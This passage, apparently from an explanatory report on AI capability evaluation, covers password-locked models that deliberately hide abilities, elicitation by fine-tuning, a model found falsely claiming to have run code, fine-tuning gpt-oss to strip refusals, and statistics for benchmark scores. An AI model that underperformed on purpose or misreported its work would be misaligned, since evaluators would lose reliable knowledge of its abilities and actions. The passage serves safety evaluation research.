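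1. They fine-tuned a capable model to do a task well. For programming, they trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters on solutions by GPT-4. Its way of answering is the strong policy.
2. They trained a much smaller model, usually Pythia-1B, to imitate the strong policy. It imitates badly, but without this step it often made no real attempt at the task. Its way of answering is the weak policy.
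3. They assembled a locking dataset in which prompts with a password have strong answers and prompts without it have weak ones.
4. They trained another copy of the capable model on that dataset.

In symbols, with x for a prompt, the locking dataset is

D = {(x, weak answer to x)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer to x)}

Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to unlock the finished model by fine-tuning it on other problems, without using the password. They knew from its score with the password how much capability there was to recover, which testers of an ordinary model never know.

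### One demonstration or several hundred

The simplest way to unlock a model is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate demonstrations (prompts paired with good answers). Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on the same few demonstrations many times, then compared the resulting scores with the ceiling, which is the score a locked model gets when given the password.

| Task | Source of demonstrations | Result of fine-tuning |
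|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | GPT-4 | Close to the ceiling, with most of the gain often from one demonstration |
| Competition mathematics | GPT-4 | Close to the ceiling, with most of the gain often from one demonstration |
| Explaining a fault in a program | Reference explanations | Quick gains, but well short of the ceiling |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | Correct answers | Close to the ceiling after a few hundred demonstrations |

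MMLU probably needs more demonstrations because each one gives only the letter of the correct option, a single token that the model can easily memorise, whereas a worked solution shows the model what good work looks like over hundreds of tokens. The locked model fell short on explaining faults because the reference explanations it was trained on were worse than the strong policy's answers. The researchers had built the strong policy for that task with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying them. When they used the strong policy's own answers as demonstrations, the locked model came very close to the ceiling on every task.

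Demonstrations from one part of a task usually unlocked the rest. Training on a single branch of mathematics restored performance in the others, and for a model locked on both mathematics and programming, demonstrations of one unlocked the other. This worked even when each part had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. On MMLU, the effect depended on the subject, and demonstrations from subjects outside the locking dataset were not very effective.

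Poor demonstrations limited the result, no matter how many were used. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama but often stayed far below the ceiling. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a real evaluation, in which Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Those demonstrations may have limited the newer model's performance.

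### When the tester can only mark the answers

For some tasks, nobody can write a good demonstration, but a person or program can still recognise a correct answer. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case with several forms of reinforcement learning. They ran 50 rounds of one form, called expert iteration. In each round, the locked model attempted 640 problems, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers before starting the next round with the improved model.

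The starting policy has to succeed sometimes. If it solves 5% of the problems, about 32 of the 640 answers are correct, so about half of the 64 answers in the next round of training are good examples. If it solves only 0.1%, slightly more than half of all rounds produce no correct answer, and the model then trains on 64 wrong ones.

The experiments showed the same pattern. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the lost performance on programming and on explaining faults, where the weak policy was sometimes right. It did worse on mathematics, because the weak policy there, Pythia-1B, almost never solved a problem. When the researchers replaced the weak policy with random tokens, reinforcement learning had no correct answers to reward, and the ability stayed hidden. Training on a few mediocre demonstrations first often helped.

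If reinforcement learning doesn't improve a model's performance on a task, that is little evidence that the model lacks the ability, unless it sometimes succeeded before training. This is a problem for safety evaluations because no human can demonstrate some of the abilities that worry evaluators most, so testers can't train the model on demonstrations instead.

### Are password locks realistic?

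Fine-tuning may have removed the locks only because fine-tuning had created them. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with small models of 18 million parameters, which they trained from scratch to apply chains of simple functions to four numbers. The weak policy treated 16 of the 32 functions as if they did nothing. Some models learned the lock from the start of training, while others learned the full task first and acquired the lock through fine-tuning. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same extent, but they still unlocked with a small number of demonstrations.

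Greenblatt and colleagues list other differences from natural cases. A password is a simple switch, whereas a real model's failure may depend on its context in complicated ways. Their weak policy was an attempt to imitate the strong one, which gave reinforcement learning a starting point that a real model may not provide. They had also trained the strong policy specifically for the task, so the hidden ability may have been unusually easy to elicit. Finally, the experiments don't cover what a model could do with tools or much more training.

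Later work supports the main result for locks of this kind. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared elicitation techniques on models trained to hide capabilities and recommended fine-tuning, the only technique that worked on programming tasks. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) tested eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning again recovered the hidden performance, but directly editing the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt, worked equally well on multiple-choice questions. For the password-locked models, however, the edit relied on activations recorded with the password present, which an auditor wouldn't have. Both studies used artificial locks, so neither shows how well fine-tuning finds abilities that became hidden naturally.

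### How few parameters are enough

Researchers know that a password-locked model has the hidden ability because they put it there. When an ordinary model scores higher after fine-tuning, testers must work out whether the training revealed an existing skill or taught a new one. One way to find out is to limit how much the training can change the model.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, let training change only a small, random selection of a model's parameters and froze the rest. The study measured how much of the benefit of full fine-tuning survived. If S(k) is the score after training k parameters, then

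share of the gap recovered = [S(k) − S(0)] / [S(all) − S(0)]

Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A carefully chosen set of fewer parameters might do as well, so the study's counts are upper bounds on the number needed.

The share recovered follows a logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grows, rising steeply in the middle and flattening towards 100%. Suppose that on some task 100 parameters recover 50% and 10,000 recover 95%, and that the curve is logistic in the logarithm of the number of parameters. The odds, meaning the share recovered divided by the share still missing, rise from 1 to 19 over two tenfold steps, or by a factor of about 4.4 per step. The share recovered is then about 81% at 1,000 parameters and 99% at 100,000. The study found logistic curves across model families, sizes and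 kinds of task, including in reasoning models.

Such small numbers suggest elicitation because so few parameters can store very little. If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits, as much as 200 characters of plain text. Few skills would fit in that space, so most of what the model needed must already have been in the frozen weights. However, the gap may be partly superficial. A model that has only been pretrained may know the answer but lose the mark because it doesn't present it in the required form, and 1,600 bits are plenty to teach a format.

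### Measuring what training adds

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how much useful information a model takes from its training examples. The measure is based on the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A model that guesses evenly among 16 possible answers gives the right one a probability of 1/16, so its loss is 4 bits. A model that is certain of the right answer has a loss of zero.

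The tester feeds the model n training examples and records the loss on each one at first sight, before the model has learned from it. Training may then continue for as long as it helps. At the end, the tester measures the finished model's average loss on fresh examples. The excess description length (EDL) is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

where ℓᵢ is the first-pass loss on example i and L is the final test loss.

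The name EDL comes from data compression. Someone could send the n correct answers to a colleague who has the questions and an identical copy of the model, and who trains that copy on each answer as it arrives. An answer takes fewer bits to send when the model predicts it better, and the whole message takes as many bits as the sum of the first-pass losses. The finished model would need n × L bits for n new answers. The difference between these two totals is the information that training has moved into the weights and that helps with new examples. If the training answers are random, the model may memorise them, but its test loss doesn't fall and the expected EDL is zero.

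A hypothetical example shows how the measure distinguishes a latent skill from an absent one. Two models are each fine-tuned for one pass over 1,000 examples. Both start by guessing among 16 answers, with a loss of 4 bits, and end with a loss of 0.5 bits, or a probability of about 71% on the right answer.

The first model has the skill and only needs to recognise the task. Its loss is 4 bits on the first example, 1 bit on the second and 0.5 bits on each of the other 998. The total is 504 bits, and subtracting 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 bits gives an EDL of 4 bits.

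The second model has to learn the skill. Its loss stays at 4 bits per example for the first 200 examples, falls steadily to 0.5 over the next 600, and remains there for the last 200. Its total loss is 800 + 1,350 + 100 = 2,250 bits, so its EDL is 1,750 bits. A tester who compared only the scores before and after training would see no difference between the two models.

If the tester stops training earlier, the final loss L is whatever the model has reached by then:

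| Training examples | Latent skill: EDL in bits | Per example | Absent skill: EDL in bits | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 4 | 0.008 | 612.5 | 1.2 |
| 800 | 4 | 0.005 | 1,750 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.004 | 1,750 | 1.75 |

Donoway and colleagues expect these two patterns in real models. If a skill is latent, EDL per example falls from the start. If the skill is absent, EDL per example may rise for a while, because examples become more useful once the model has learned some parts of the skill.

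They also preview experiments on models from the Llama and Qwen families. In one test, they first taught a model a skill it lacked, such as multiplication with unfamiliar notation, and then measured EDL on the target task. Teaching the skill first cut the information needed for the target task by a factor of 10 to 100 and changed the pattern from teaching to elicitation. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed whether the skill was present. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports EDL experiments on tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension, and likewise found that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching for comparable performance.

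### What EDL leaves open

Evidence of a latent skill requires a large improvement in performance as well as a low EDL. After ten examples in the table, the model without the skill has the lower EDL because it has learned nothing yet. An unfamiliar answer format also makes EDL harder to interpret, because a model learns the format quickly, which produces a brief early change in EDL even when the skill is absent. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the response that contains the answer.

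EDL is an average over the test examples, so a narrow skill may barely change it. If training teaches a rule that saves one bit on 1% of questions, the expected gain is only 0.01 bits per question. This hardly matters for a test of general arithmetic, but a dangerous ability might help on only a few questions.

The result also depends on the training algorithm, so comparisons between models must use the same one. The theory covers supervised fine-tuning and hasn't yet been extended to reinforcement learning, which developers often use for their most demanding tests. EDL also doesn't show how the model produces its better answers, which may come from understanding the task or from a statistical shortcut. Many real skills are probably part latent and part absent, and no EDL value separates the two.

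For safety, the distinction between latent and absent abilities matters mainly as an estimate of how hard an ability would be to obtain. Anyone with access to the weights and a handful of examples can easily bring out a latent ability. Adding an absent one takes data, computing power and expertise, but for an attacker who has all three, it makes no difference whether training revealed the ability or taught it.

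Restricted training may also help auditors find behaviours that a model shows only in rare contexts. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained models on overt examples of a behaviour while allowing only a fraction of an adapter, a small set of added weights, to change. One model they tested, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run, although it didn't do this on ordinary test prompts. Training 5% of the adapter brought this behaviour to 64% of the level reached by training all of it. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had never found in the model.

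The method depends on training the right fraction of the model's parameters. When too few were trained the model learned nothing, and when all of them were trained it learned everything, so the difference disappeared. Training between 3% and 25% usually worked, though not for a model whose hidden behaviour was leaving tasks unfinished. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. Their results also concern what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, so they support the reasoning behind the parameter study but don't test it directly.

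### From a test score to an upper bound

Testers can compare their effort with an attacker's, but this bounds only the risk of human misuse. Redwood Research also considers that the model itself may perform better in deployment than in the test, because something in the deployment brings out an ability that the test did not.

One approach is to prompt a helpful-only model, which is trained to comply with every request. The developer lists possible causes of underperformance, then argues that the helpful-only training has removed most of them and that the rest are unlikely. This training is good at removing habits that show up everywhere, such as an aversion to harmful tasks. The weakness of this approach is that the list may leave out causes that nobody has thought of.

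Fine-tuning on the dangerous task, or on something like it, gives the developer a stronger argument. It has three premises:

1. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. Underperformance leads to a worse training signal, meaning a higher loss or a lower reward.
3. Where the training signal is worse, training removes the underperformance.

If all three hold, the fine-tuned model's score on the test should be close to the best it would do in deployment on similar tasks.

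The first premise is plausible when training and test tasks are a random split of one large set, but dangerous tasks are scarce. Redwood Research gives the example of ten tasks, five for training and five for testing, where the model might underperform on only one task, which ended up in the test set. The results from password-locked models are somewhat reassuring, because demonstrations from one field usually unlocked others. But this was less reliable on MMLU, and a developer can't assume that a real failure affects tasks as uniformly as a password lock does.

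The second premise holds only if the people who write the demonstrations or mark the answers are at least as good as the model. They have the advantage of time, since a person can spend a week preparing an example of something an agent does in five minutes. That may not be enough when the model's best strategy is unlike anything a person would do. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. An agent trained to copy the experts could lose a habit that works well for it. The experiment with Llama's demonstrations shows the same failure on a small scale, because it trained the locked model to perform below its ability.

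Greenblatt and colleagues provide good evidence for the third premise when demonstrations are good, since one or a few hundred were enough. Their mathematics result is evidence against it for reinforcement learning, which removed little of the underperformance because the model rarely found a correct answer to reward. Rare failures are also difficult to correct. If a model fails on one training task in a thousand, fixing that failure barely changes the average loss, even though that task may be the dangerous one. Redwood Research also suggests that a future model might learn over weeks of use in ways that no training run can reproduce. Deliberate underperformance by a model would make all three premises less reliable, so a developer who cannot rule it out needs separate evidence that it is unlikely.

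Researchers can test this argument by hiding an ability on purpose and checking whether elicitation finds it, as Greenblatt and colleagues did. Such a test can only recover performance that somebody has already seen, so it can't rule out a higher ability that everyone has missed. Even with a sound upper bound on a model's ability at the test tasks, evaluators still have to infer the actual risk from those tasks, and fine-tuning doesn't make that inference more reliable.

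The argument therefore justifies an upper bound only under conditions that a developer must defend case by case. It's strongest for tasks with many examples, expert demonstrations and answers that are easy to check. A developer can also leave a safety margin so slightly incomplete elicitation wouldn't change the decision.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In 2025, before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in two risky fields, biology and cybersecurity. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so testing only the released version would have revealed little about what others could turn it into. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had expert staff, good training software and a computing budget of millions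 of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance, which reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% without hurting performance on a general science benchmark. They then trained one version of the model on biology tasks with a web browser and another on 264 cybersecurity exercises with a command line, keeping the professional-level exercises for the final test. They compared the results mainly with those of o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below "High", the capability level at which its safety policy requires stronger safeguards.

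Fine-tuning raised scores sharply on some biology tests. The released model scored about 0% on one set of long-form questions because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of 20%. Such gains came partly from ending the refusals and partly from greater ability. The fine-tuned model remained below the expert baseline of 54% on finding errors in laboratory protocols, despite training aimed at that weakness. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology benchmarks and lower on the other three. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight rival, with browsing.

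Fine-tuning barely improved performance in cybersecurity. The score on professional exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried imitating successful solutions and choosing the best of several proposed actions, but no method added more than four points. The original model had never refused these tasks and had already been trained extensively to use tools, so there was little hidden capability left to elicit. Most of its failures were general, such as poor use of time.

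Repeated attempts were the remaining route to a higher score. To estimate how many an attacker would need, the researchers fitted the curve

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the success rate per attempt and α allows for attempts that repeat the same mistakes. With α = 1 the attempts are independent, and a smaller α means that each extra attempt helps less. The fit gave 367 attempts for a 75% success rate on the professional exercises. An attacker could afford that in private but would risk discovery on a live system.

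The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field. METR (2025) assessed the method as an outside reviewer but did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. That strengthens their finding that the release added little to what was already available. The comparison with o3 gives less assurance about absolute risk, because if OpenAI's earlier assessment underestimated o3's risk, the comparison would underestimate gpt-oss's risk too.

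They acknowledge that their training sets were small, their scaffolds were simple, and further training on biological texts might restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. Their result is a reasonable upper bound on what an attacker could achieve with similar resources and the techniques of mid-2025, but OpenAI can't withdraw the weights if better techniques appear.

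## How many test results become one number

A test run produces hundreds or thousands of results, usually a pass or a fail for each task. A formula combines them into one score, and every formula discards information. Accuracy, the simplest, discards which questions the model got right. Other formulas rely on assumptions about what makes a task difficult. The choice of formula can determine whether one model seems to be ahead of another, or whether progress looks gradual or sudden.

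### The margin of error of a percentage

Accuracy is the share p of n questions that a model answers correctly. If the questions are a random sample of all the questions the benchmark could have asked, another sample would give a slightly different share. The standard error is the typical size of that variation:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured score.

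Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, that score 83.6% and 86.7% on HumanEval's 164 programming problems, a difference of only five problems. Their standard errors are 2.9 and 2.7 points. If the scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, or about 4 points. The 95% interval for Dreadnought's lead runs from roughly −5 to +11 points, so the lead could easily be noise.

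Since both models attempted the same problems, a paired comparison, which uses only the problems on which they differ, is more precise. Suppose there are 15 of these, and Dreadnought solved ten and Galleon five. The standard error of the lead falls to about 2.4 points and the interval narrows to between −2 and +8, which still includes zero. Fifteen tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly about 30% of the time. If the models kept differing at this rate, a benchmark would need nearly 400 problems before a three-point lead exceeded the margin of error.

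The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but reading tests often ask many questions about one passage. A model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller corrects for this by adding a term for related questions:

(clustered standard error)² = (standard error)² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every such pair in both orders. If a model tends to get related questions right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the margin of error grows.

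DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. In results from Anthropic's models, correcting for related questions raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. The same correction nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, but raised it by only a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test.

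Randomness in the model's answers adds to the error. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, warns that scores from two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. A tester can reduce this variation by asking each question several times and averaging the results, but the variation due to the choice of questions remains. In an example by Miller, the model's chances of success on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Asking every question twice then cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

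Making the model always pick its most probable token can save compute, since every run gives the same answers, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the variance of the score. On a true-or-false test, a question that the model would get right 60% of the time becomes a certain success, and one it would get right 40% of the time becomes a certain failure. In this example, the variance is the same as with one random answer per question, and repeating the test can no longer reduce it.

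### When every step has to be right

Before averaging the results, the tester has to decide what counts as a correct answer. That decision is central to a dispute about emergent abilities, which researchers defined as abilities that are absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and impossible to predict by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Such abilities would worry safety researchers because a larger model might acquire a dangerous one without warning.

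Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the scoring rule produces most of the jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer needs L tokens, then

chance that the whole answer is right ≈ p^L

average number of wrong tokens ≈ L × (1 − p)

The first formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge isn't true, though they found it close enough to reproduce the published curves. The same arithmetic applies to a task with ten steps:

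| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |

Each model in the table makes one error fewer than the model above it. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the first three appear almost useless and the last appears to have made a breakthrough. A small test exaggerates the effect. On 100 tasks, the weakest model would score exactly zero about nine times in ten, so its ability would look absent when it was only rare. (Pass@k distorts the score in the opposite direction, because one success is enough.)

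Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy rose sharply with model size when answers had four or five digits. When the researchers scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models performed above chance.

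They then examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks on which researchers had reported many emergent abilities. More than 92% of those reports used one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules, which required the model either to match the right answer exactly or to choose the right option. A direct comparison provides stronger evidence. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models seemed to improve suddenly at multiple choice, the jump disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

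Later work found jumps that remain when the scoring rule changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters and compared their test scores with their loss on the training text. On MMLU, accuracy stayed at about 25%, the chance level for four-option questions, until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. Even the probability the models gave to the correct option, a continuous measure, showed the same threshold.

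The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues caution that a better Brier score does not always mean better performance. A model that picks one of four options at random with complete confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better). If it instead gives each option a probability of 25%, its score halves to 0.75, even though it is no better at picking the right answer. Smooth improvement in the Brier score can therefore be as misleading as a sudden jump.

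*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained to add numbers with different random seeds, which set the chance elements of training. The results fell into two clusters even under a continuous measure of error, so some runs had learned much more than others. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also objects to the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used in part of their BIG-Bench analysis. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below the threshold for emergence, despite the 70-point jump between the last two.

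Schaeffer and colleagues showed that an all-or-nothing score is poor evidence of a sudden change inside a model, but not that sudden changes never happen. Forecasters should also track partial credit, because it can reveal progress while the all-or-nothing score is still near zero. Users may still care only about the all-or-nothing score when a partly correct answer is useless, such as a bank account number with one wrong digit.

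### Time horizons

A pass rate depends on how hard the tasks are. METR's time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes.

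METR estimates the horizon by fitting a logistic curve to a model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how fast success falls each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. Replacing P(success) with any other success rate q and solving for t gives the horizon at that rate:

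horizon at q = h × 2^(−ln(q/(1 − q))/β)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. For an 80% success rate, q/(1 − q) is 4, and its natural logarithm is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the task has to be shorter by a factor of 2^2.31, or about five. The 80% horizon is therefore about 65 minutes. This means that a model with a 50% horizon of more than five hours would fail about one in five tasks that take a person an hour. Another model with the same 50% horizon but a slope of 0.9 would have an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes, so the headline 50% figure alone is not enough to work out the 80% horizon.

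At a 99% success rate, the first model's horizon would be under two minutes, but that figure relies heavily on the assumption that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models by fitting a flexible curve instead of a straight line. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and was close to the straight line elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Unlike the 80% calculation above, the 99% calculation crosses the range where difficulty hardly changed.

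The result also depends on details of the fit, such as regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values. In March 2026, METR reported that fixing a mistake in its regularization had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models. Strong models are more sensitive because they pass most of the tasks, which leaves few results near the 50% point to constrain the curve. For example, if a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks, a slope of 0.6 gives a 50% horizon of 5.0 hours, and a slope of 0.55 gives 5.7 hours. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve mostly give results within METR's published intervals, which are wide because the results depend heavily on which tasks are in the set.

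METR narrowed the intervals in January 2026 by adding tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the total from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimated time horizon to 2.3 times. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest, so the time scale is least certain on the tasks that test the strongest models.

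In another note for METR that month, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and mistake the horizon for how long an AI can work independently. The hours refer to human labour, and a model might finish a five-hour task in twenty minutes.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks have no human timings. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate difficulty from the models' scores instead, and Epoch AI uses their method for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The formula is

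score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A steep slope means that the tasks are of similar difficulty, so scores rise quickly once models reach that level.

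If an easy benchmark has difficulty 1 and a hard one has difficulty 2.5, both with a slope of 2, a model with capability 2 should score 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. A model with capability 3 should score 98% and 73%. The same improvement in capability adds 10 points on the easy benchmark and 46 on the hard one, so raw percentages from different benchmarks don't belong on the same scale. The formula can also estimate missing scores. A model that took only the hard test and scored 50% must have capability 2.5, and should score about 95% on the easy one.

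Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of all possible pairs. They left out models scored on three or fewer benchmarks, because the scale depends on models scored on several benchmarks to link those benchmarks together. A program sets every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1, then adjusts them to minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large values.

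Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues give WinoGrande, a test of working out what pronouns refer to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch shifts and stretches the scale for its published index, which puts GPT-5 at 150. Therefore, only the differences between models' ECI values are meaningful.

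Time horizons offer one way to interpret those differences. Ho and colleagues found that, on their original scale, a model's time horizon in minutes is roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is its capability, so an increase of about 0.19 in capability doubles the horizon. For o3, with a capability of 2.51, the formula gives 108 minutes, close to METR's figure of about 110. This match is weaker evidence for the formula if o3 was among the models used to fit it.

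The fit uses each benchmark's average score, so the results depend on how people divide questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves effectively doubles its weight, even though the questions and answers stay the same. Suppose a model's coding score implies a capability of 2.0 and its mathematics score implies 2.6. If both tests have equal influence, the estimate is 2.3. Splitting the coding test gives two results that imply 2.0 and one that implies 2.6, so the estimate drops to 2.2.

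Results for individual questions would remove this problem, but many benchmarks don't publish them. Using them would also change what the score means. Item response theory, a method from human testing, gives each question its own difficulty and slope. Jo and Wilson note that under this method, two models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates because they missed different questions.

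Combining benchmarks into one index does not fix their flaws. Some scores come from outside sources that used different scaffolds, so differences in elicitation affect the index. On a four-option test, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%, but the basic curve goes down to 0%. On the newest benchmarks, almost every model scores near the bottom, where the curve is flat, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are.

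### A weighted average

The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, is simpler. It is a weighted average of benchmark scores:

index = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … , with weights that add up to 1

In an average, anyone can see how much each test counts, whereas a benchmark's influence on the ECI depends on its slope, which models took it and what other tests are in the collection. But an average doesn't account for how difficult each test is. If a model scores 90%, 80% and 40% on three equally weighted tests, its index is 70. If the publisher replaces the first test with a harder one on which the model scores 30%, the index falls to 50, although the model hasn't changed. Values from different versions of the index are therefore not comparable, and the publisher must recalculate older models' scores under the new version to produce a trend line.

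Adding a harder test to the ECI doesn't automatically lower every model's value, because the ECI can assign that test a higher difficulty. However, each new result changes the whole fit, so a model's ECI can shift slightly even if nobody has retested the model.

### How far behind published papers are

Gringras and Salahshoor used the ECI to measure how far published research lags behind the best available models. For each paper, they took the highest-rated model it evaluated and subtracted its ECI from that of the best model publicly available on the date of the evaluation. The median gap was 10.45 points across 12,668 papers. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. (Starace cites a median of 10.85 points for 4,766 papers. In the audit's September 2026 revision, 4,766 is only the number of papers whose full text a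 program could read.)

The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed evaluation date. Most papers don't state one, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. Assuming no delay raises the median to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. In the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median was 3.52, but those papers may come from unusually careful researchers, so their figure isn't necessarily typical. Many papers also name only "ChatGPT", which the audit counted as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Using the date to interpret that name gives a median of 9.01.

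The median gap was positive in every field and under every assumption about dates, which is good evidence that published studies tend to test models behind the frontier. The 10.45 figure is much less certain.

Fuller reporting would make such guesses unnecessary. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 1.18% of the full-text papers they could assess disclosed every setting that applied to their model. They propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, including the exact model version, the evaluation date, the reasoning setting, and the tools and scaffold. Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card on which researchers also state and justify their statistical assumptions, including what they mean by capability. Both take little work compared with running the tests. The checklist would help more, because readers who can recalculate a standard error themselves still have no way to recover an unrecorded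 prompt.

Testers could also replace the single score with a curve that shows performance at several computing budgets. This would be useful because the models McFadyen and colleagues tested were often still improving at the token limit. Suppose one model scores 45% with 100,000 tokens per task, 52% with a million and 54% with ten million, while another scores 30%, 52% and 70% with the same budgets. A table of scores at a million tokens would show a tie. A company that wants quick, cheap answers should choose the first model, but a safety evaluator concerned about well-funded attackers should worry more about the second.

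## How choosing by score inflates the score

A developer finishes training with ten versions of a model, runs them all on the same benchmark and publishes the highest score. That score is probably too high, even if nobody cheated and the questions never leaked, because the top version is likely to have had some luck that won't carry over to new questions. The same thing happens when a buyer picks the top model on a leaderboard. If a tester tries forty prompts and reports the best prompt's score on the same questions used to choose it, part of the measured elicitation gap is also luck.

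### Four types of failure

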